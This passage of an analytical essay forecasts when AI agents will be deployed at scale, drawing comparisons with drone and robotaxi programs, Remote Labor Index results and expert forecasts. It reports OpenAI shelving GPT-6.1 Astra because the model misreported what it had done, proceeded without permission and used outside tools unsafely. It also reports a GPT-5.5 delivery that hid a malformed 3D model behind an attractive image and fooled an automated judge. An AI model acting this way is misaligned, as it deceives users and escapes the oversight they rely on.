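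The US military has also adopted AI software faster than autonomous vehicles. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, Maven, a system that helps staff find targets, raised the number they could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. People still direct the work that Maven speeds up, so it is not an autonomy program in the sense used here. Its success shows how quickly an organization can adopt software that helps with an existing job, though Steckler adds that faster targeting did not bring strategic success in Iran.

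Figures for other kinds of business are harder to interpret. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) reported that 81 percent of marketing technology leaders were piloting AI agents or already using them, but that figure does not show how many had moved past a pilot. Of the leaders piloting or using agents, 45 percent said vendors' agents did not perform as promised.

Business spending on AI had reached $176.8 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion the year before, according to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (Blake, 2026). In a Boston Consulting Group index that Blake also reports, nearly half of companies were getting meaningful value from AI, compared with about 5 percent in 2025. The index covers all AI, not just agents, and companies may have become more generous about what they call value. Still, it is compatible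 with Forrester's finding that three quarters of projects miss their targets, because a company with two projects would have a 44 percent chance of at least one success.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a job AI agents can finish alone, which surveys of managers cannot show. It used 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them obtained through a freelancing platform, including product designs, architectural drawings, animated videos and data analyses. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost about $633, while the median was 11.5 hours and $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

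In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI, reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

Part of the rise came from giving the agents a better setup. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. A company that wanted the work done would presumably do the same, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for deployment.

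The index excludes projects that require physical labor or conversations with the client, and work whose quality only becomes clear later, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably make the results better than they would be across all freelance work. But the index also excludes back-end programming, because it was hard to judge on the researchers' platform, and coding is among the things agents do best.

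Ordinary office work may be harder in another way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The researchers checked that the freelance briefs contained everything the worker needed, but an employee often has to know things that nobody wrote down, which may explain part of the difference.

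### What agents share with vehicles

Rare failures are a problem for AI agents too. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed about 95 percent of the time. An agent may perform perfectly when demonstrated on a familiar task but fail when customers make unusual requests, just as a robotaxi may fail when pedestrians behave unexpectedly.

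Companies can collect evidence about agents much faster than about self-driving cars. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 task in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a serious error. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would finish those in three days, though somebody would have to check the results. RAND's hundred cars would have needed 12.5 years to show that their fatality rate matched human drivers'. But evidence about an agent goes out of date sooner, because developers replace their models often.

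Responsibility is as unclear for agents as it was for automated highways. When an agent makes a costly mistake, the developer, the company using it and the employee who approved the result can each blame the others. Blake's October article reports that only 38 percent of organizations had a formal policy on governing AI in May 2026, and that 63 percent of firms with AI-related security breaches had none. The second figure is not evidence that a policy prevents breaches because, by the first, 62 percent of all organizations had none either.

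An agent can also threaten the people who have to work with it, as the carrier strike drone threatened pilots' careers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports a theory from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs. Workers who admit to sabotage could mean anything from ignoring a tool to feeding it bad data, so the survey is weak evidence of how much damage the resistance does. Steckler expects software-only tools to be easier to build and spread than drones, but to run into the same inertia. He notes that the US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

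The Remote Labor Index makes it possible to estimate how much a client could afford to spend on checking an agent's work. Suppose a client pays *a* for an agent to try first and *h* for a person to check the result, then hires a professional for *H* if the work is not acceptable. With a success rate of *s*, the expected cost is *a* + *h* + (1 − *s*) × *H*. The agent saves money only if *a* + *h* is less than *s* × *H*.

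The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. On the average $633 project, a 15.8 percent success rate saves $100, so an agent that used its whole budget would lose money even if checking were free. A 41.3 percent success rate saves $261, which would leave $111 for checking after a $150 attempt, or about five hours at the professionals' average rate of $22 an hour. On the median $200 project, the same rate saves only $83, so using an agent saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than that. Many attempts probably would, since $150 was a ceiling. The calculation also assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This is consistent with the Center's finding that success rates did not fall as the professionals' working time rose.

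AI does not yet check other AIs' work well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On two newer models, the judge passed two to three times as many projects as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. Detecting this required opening and inspecting the 3D file.

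Human checkers can fail too, as Uber's safety driver did in the fatal crash in Tempe. According to Blake's November article, the consultancy Thoughtworks warned of "human in the loop theater", in which approval becomes a box to tick. In the CambrianEdge.ai survey, 62 percent of organizations had no defined process for reviewing AI's work.

### Why agents are easier to deploy

A robotaxi company needs more cars and depots to grow, but a company with one working refund agent can start a thousand more without building anything. Running them still costs money. Menlo Ventures found that companies spent 2.5 times their initial AI budgets in 2025, and Thoughtworks listed controlling running costs among the main difficulties with agents. Because these costs arise as the agent works, a sponsor can limit them by giving it less to do, but it can't reduce the cost of a depot it has already built that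 way.

Many of an AI agent's mistakes can be undone, such as a bad code change or a wrong calendar entry, though others, such as a leaked customer list or a payment to a thief, cannot. Companies risk less by trying an agent when its mistakes can be undone, which probably also leads to more withdrawals. The 74 percent of enterprises that had withdrawn a customer-facing agent had all deployed one first, and some may have redeployed it after fixing it. Withdrawing its self-driving cars was far more expensive for Cruise.

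Companies can also release AI agents more gradually than self-driving cars. Waymo expanded street by street, but each car had to handle everything on its route from the first driverless ride. A company can have an agent draft refunds for a person to approve, then let it pay those under $20 without approval, and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. The agent is useful at each stage, which was true of Predator but not of Aquila.

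The biggest difference between AI agents and these vehicles is that thousands of agent projects can rely on the same model, so a weakness in it affects all of them. In June 2025 Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma said that most proposed uses of agents lacked value because "current models don't have the maturity and agency" for complex goals. If she was right, thousands of failed projects from that period amount to little more than one piece of evidence, about models that developers have since replaced. Many companies should then succeed at about the same time, and the jump in Boston Consulting Group's index fits this. A developer that had to withdraw a widely used model could also harm thousands of companies at once.

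Only some AI agents are comparable to ambitious autonomy programs. An agent that could move large sums, prescribe drugs or control a power station has much in common with a robotaxi, because its mistakes could harm outsiders and nobody could undo them. The abandonment rates of drones and robotaxis are a reasonable starting point for estimating how often such agents will be abandoned. An agent that writes code or drafts replies is closer to business software. The successes in Boston Consulting Group's index were mostly in narrow uses where companies could measure the results, which suggests that businesses have so far done best with agents that resemble business software.

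### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

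Jain gave the details to the Wall Street Journal. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead of releasing this one.

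OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked OpenAI second overall. OpenAI had aimed for October and released the replacement by mid-November, so the cancellation delayed the capability by seven weeks at most. The Army took three years after cancelling Hunter to use it over Kosovo, even though it already owned the aircraft.

OpenAI paid to build GPT-6.1 Astra, meant to release it and then gave it up, which fits the definition of a cancellation. Skipping a version is arguably different from cancelling a drone program, because OpenAI's larger effort never stopped and its customers still had GPT-6 Astra. Anyone compiling an abandonment rate for agents would have to decide whether each version is a separate program. If each version counts, developers could abandon a large share of their programs and still deploy agents almost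 on schedule.

Quick retries help only with faults that developers can find quickly. OpenAI caught these faults in its own tests before release, whereas the Pentagon learned of many of Hunter's faults after ordering it. A fault that appears once in a million tasks could go undetected in the same tests and then affect thousands of companies. Zeff also mentions a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving across the industry, so other developers may have the same problem.

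The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra also affect how much effort checking takes. If an agent misreports what it did, its user has to inspect the work directly, however capable the agent is.

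## Forecasting when AI agents will be deployed at scale

OpenAI lost at most seven weeks when it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, but a bank or a hospital may need years before it lets any agent work unsupervised. A forecast of deployment at scale has to cover both delays. It also has to define "at scale", because different definitions can change the forecast date by years.

### Three thresholds

| Threshold | Companies reach it when |
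|---|---|
| Broad use | Half of large firms use at least one agent in regular operations |
| Delegated work | Agents do a tenth of all paid work, with nobody approving each step |
| High-stakes use | In a field such as prescribing drugs, agents make a tenth of the decisions that could seriously harm someone, with nobody approving each one |

The exact levels are arbitrary.

AI agents may already be in broad use among businesses. In the survey of large enterprises, 74 percent had withdrawn a customer-facing agent, so if the sample is representative, at least that many had deployed one by mid-2026. But a firm that uses an agent may give it very little of the work. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.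 Their critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quote these figures in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* without disputing them. The gap is similar among organizations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88 percent of those surveyed used AI in 2025, but their use of agents was still at an early stage.

If half of all firms use agents and give them 1 percent of their work, agents do 0.5 percent of all work. That share has to double a little more than four times to reach 10 percent. Agents would reach that level just over four years after broad use if their share doubles every year, or just over two years after if it doubles every six months.

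### The retry calculation

The history of drones and robotaxis suggests four inputs for estimating when the first success will come: the chance *p* that one attempt succeeds, the length *d* of an attempt in years, the number *n* of attempts running at once, and the time *T* that a shared obstacle takes to clear. An attempt is one try at getting an agent to do a job well enough that its users keep it.

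Average wait = *T* + *d* / (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

The denominator is the chance that at least one attempt in a round succeeds. The formula assumes that attempts are independent once the obstacle has cleared, and that somebody always tries again.

If attempts run one after another and each has an independent 20 percent chance of success, the first success takes five attempts on average. That is 40 years if each attempt lasts eight years, as Aquila did, and 2.5 years if each lasts six months. If 20 such attempts run at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98.8 percent.

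| Attempts | Average wait, eight-year attempts | Average wait, six-month attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, 20% chance each | 40 years | 2.5 years |
| One at a time, 10% chance each | 80 years | 5 years |
| 5 at once, 20% chance each | 11.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 20 at once, 20% chance each | 8.1 years | 0.5 years |
| 20 at once, 5% chance each | 12.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 20 at once, 20% chance each, after a shared obstacle that takes 5 years to clear | 13.1 years | 5.5 years |

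When sponsors make one attempt at a time, the chance of success and the length of an attempt matter equally, since halving the chance lengthens the average wait as much as doubling the length. With 20 attempts at once, the chance of success matters much less. If each attempt takes six months, cutting the chance from 20 to 5 percent adds only about three months to the average wait. The length of an attempt still matters, because the average wait can't be shorter than one attempt. An obstacle that all companies share adds its full duration to the wait, however many companies are trying. Because attempts to deploy agents are short and numerous, the duration of shared obstacles is the most important of the four inputs for agents.

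The number of attempts needed varies widely around the average. With a 20 percent chance of success per attempt, the first five attempts all fail about a third of the time. The formula also assumes *p* is constant, but agents' chances improve as developers release better models. If the chance starts at 20 percent and rises by ten percentage points with each attempt, the first success takes about three attempts on average instead of five.

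The length of an attempt includes the time needed to find out whether it worked. Suppose a hospital will let an agent decide alone only if serious errors occur in fewer than 1 decision in 100,000. By the 3/*p* rule, where *p* is now the error rate, the hospital needs about 300,000 decisions without a serious error. At 100 decisions a day, that takes eight years, which makes the project as long as Aquila, while in a call center it would last six months.

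A hundred hospitals could collect the same evidence in a month if they shared their data. They could also do it without putting patients at risk by having an agent record what it would have done while a doctor makes the real decision. Somebody would still have to work out who was right whenever the two disagreed, and some mistakes take months to show up in a patient.

High benchmark scores are a poor substitute for this evidence. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles complex professional work. A forecaster who counts the time to deployment from a benchmark result will therefore usually start counting too early.

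### From first success to wide use

In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages: new capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. In programming, language models supplied the capability, and companies then built code editors on top of them. Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products".

Integration takes up much of this time. Each firm has to connect an agent to its records, decide what the agent may do and rewrite its procedures for itself. Agents can write some of the connecting software, so this delay should shrink as they improve, but managers still have to agree on the new procedures.

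Better technology is less likely to resolve questions of liability. The State of AI Report (2026) predicts that within a year Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents. It also predicts that a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. Since these are still predictions, the rules remain unsettled even for shopping.

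Oversight can limit how much a firm uses an agent. A firm with five people who can each check 40 of an agent's tasks a day can delegate only 200 tasks a day if it checks every one, however good the agent is. Checking one task in ten raises the limit to 2,000, but the firm then has to accept any errors in the unchecked tasks.

Regulators can delay an agent's use in one field or stop a model's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey that asked experts when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Such a restriction would delay every project that relies on the model.

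Software agents will probably take longer to spread than to succeed for the first time. If 20 companies make six-month attempts at once, at least one succeeds, and wide use takes another four years, the total is about 4.5 years. Halving the length of the attempts would save three months, while halving the time to spread would save two years.

### The debate over slow diffusion

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will spread through the economy at the usual pace for new technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will, at least for tasks with serious consequences. In earlier work they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, since nobody can foresee every situation in which a complicated model will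 be used. One sepsis prediction tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

They also cite self-driving cars. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the technology further. This cycle took more than two decades because safety limited how far companies could expand at each step.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, but that the boldest will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Most of this happened without a hospital or law firm formally adopting AI. The group thinks the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and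 can use a new model immediately to build the next one. The group concedes that robots and factories face more barriers.

Both sides could be right about their own examples. A doctor who asks ChatGPT whether a treatment plan has any red flags still chooses the treatment, so the 76 percent figure is evidence of broad use but not of high-stakes use. The sepsis tool, by contrast, had to raise alarms on its own, and the hospital was responsible for the result.

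The boldest user determines how quickly agents are deployed only where nobody can stop it. An AI company can use agents to write its own code without asking permission. Cruise also moved quickly, but California took its driverless cars off the road. A reckless early user can even slow down others. The Army's Fahey feared that a single incident with an armed robot would have this effect.

The two sides also disagree about how much evidence a machine needs. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why a future AI should need decades of data, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. That is a good answer if the difficulty is learning, but regulators also need proof. They license teenagers after a short test because they have a century of experience with human drivers. They have no such record for a new machine, so an AI that learned to drive in an hour would still have to drive millions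 of miles to show that it rarely kills people.

The critics' strongest argument is that very capable AI could shorten the delays, for instance by helping officials write rules or companies prepare evidence. It could speed up paperwork and integration fairly soon. It is harder to see how it would persuade a hospital or an insurer to accept liability, except by building up a good record, which takes time.

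### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in November 2024. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that existing technology could in theory automate more than half of those hours. The first figure measures expected use and the second technical potential, so the gap gives only a rough idea of how much delay the experts expected.

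Assisted hours include work that a person directs throughout, so delegated work should come later. If agents did a third of the assisted hours unsupervised, they would do 6 percent of all work in 2030, short of the threshold. The forecast may also be somewhat low, because the organizers told the experts that the starting point was 2 percent, and a later version of the underlying study put it at about 4 percent.

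The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050.

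The panel's 50 percent date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives this century, which leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't. If we treat the panel as a single forecaster, the overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the 50 percent forecast for 2050 and the 75 percent forecast for 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not closer to 2057.

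The panel may be underestimating how quickly AI will improve. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding 80 percent of the time. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours. The panel's adoption forecasts may still be right, because adoption depends on other things.

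The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By its August 16, 2026 update, the group expected the milestone slightly sooner. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance that it would arrive by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. He had lowered both figures from the group's model because they seemed too confident.

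The August update bases its favored method on uplift, *u*, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In its simplest version, *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

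| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | May 2029 |
| *u* − 1 doubles every ten months | Early 2030 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Anthropic's employees estimated an average current uplift of 4 in April 2026, while METR's experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2. The first figure is probably too high, since people tend to overrate a tool they like, and the second is probably too low, since METR thought programmers who found AI useful were less likely to join its study. Still, most of the forecast dates fall within two years of one another, and they depend more on the speed of growth than on the starting point. The group's full model gives an earlier date because AI in it speeds up its own development. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project update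 quoted a median of October 2027 for the version based on Kokotajlo's uplift estimates, with an 80 percent range from November 2026 to May 2031.

The group's earlier method was less stable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized it because changing one of its 33 inputs could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August update uses three methods that gave similar dates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

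Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have also moved their dates back and forth. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they shifted later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026. The popularity of *AI as Normal Technology* has had similar swings. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that people warmed to the view after a disappointing release of GPT-5, since one product should not change anyone's forecast by much.

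| Forecast | Question | Answer | Delay between capability and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | Share of US working hours that AI assists by 2030 | 18% | Included, because the question counts actual use |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Year when most panelists agree AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 | Partly included. The system must be on sale at a limited price, but few people need to use it |
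| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 (Halstead) | Left out, apart from use inside the leading AI company |
| METR, 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 | Covers AI companies only |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Spread of AI in high-consequence tasks | Slow, with past delays lasting decades | Central to the forecast |

The AI Futures Project clarified in August that its forecast dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, although the group's published notes implied the opposite. Its dates are therefore best read as the earliest plausible ones, and they may not be strictly comparable with the group's older dates.

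Delay explains only part of the disagreement. According to the same reader's comment, Kokotajlo's median for an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was November 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for a broadly similar system. Selling a working system and persuading a panel that it exists should not take two decades, so Kokotajlo and the panel must disagree mainly about how fast capabilities will improve.

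### Routine software work

There is perhaps a 75 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, agents will make half of the ordinary code changes at firms with their own programmers, with people reviewing only the finished result. This is likely because attempts are short, thousands run at once, firms can undo most bad changes, and programmers already use agents every day. This threshold for routine software work is also lower than the Automated Coder milestone, because a firm can reach it and still want to keep every programmer.

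The main risk to this date is a weakness that the models share. If agents keep misreporting what they have done, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, people will have to check their work more closely. The number of reviewers will then limit how much a firm can delegate. Reaching a tenth of all paid work is harder, because that includes jobs whose results can't be tested as easily as code. The early 2030s is a reasonable estimate for that.

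### Physical machines

The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. Waymo gives about 650,000 rides a week, or 34 million a year, which is about 1 percent of the total if Americans take roughly 3 billion ride-hailing trips a year. Reaching 20 percent would take around 67,000 cars as busy as Waymo's are now. The 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would provide about 6 percent, so the industry would have to more than triple its fleet in the next three years.

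That is possible, but the companies have to build every car, and Waymo has already had to stop driving on freeways. A date between 2030 and 2033 seems more likely than one before 2030. Other forecasters of autonomous vehicles have become more cautious. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that experts' expected dates have slipped by an average of one to two years since a 2023 survey, and that they now expect large-scale use of robotaxis worldwide in 2030. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035 and warns that earlier predictions were too optimistic.

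A higher threshold for deployment at scale gives a much later date for the same cars. In California, where Waymo is furthest ahead, its share of all driving would have to grow 24-fold to reach 1 percent, which would take until 2031 if the share doubled every year. Success with taxis would only partly help robots for warehouses, farms or armies, because each kind needs its own hardware and testing.

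### High-stakes decisions

For decisions that could seriously harm someone, a forecaster can add up the time each step takes. Suppose regulators and insurers take four years to settle the rules in one field, trials take two more, and agents then start with 0.1 percent of decisions. To reach 10 percent, that share has to double 6.6 times. The whole process would take 12.6 years at one doubling a year, ending in mid-2039, or 9.3 years at two doublings a year, ending in early 2036.

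All of these inputs are guesses, but they show which steps take the most time. Making the agent twice as good would not change the total unless it also sped up rulemaking, trials or adoption. Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project might halve the time for each step, which moves the earlier date to 2031. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might add another decade, citing the European study of smaller airline crews, where the regulator stopped because nobody could show that one pilot was as safe as two.

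Some fields will deploy agents at scale much sooner than others. An agent that approves small loans can build a track record quickly, and a bank can calculate what its mistakes cost. An agent that controls a power station has few chances to show how it handles an emergency, so its operators may keep a person in charge long after agents prescribe routine drugs. Hospitals could save about two years by running trials while regulators write the rules.
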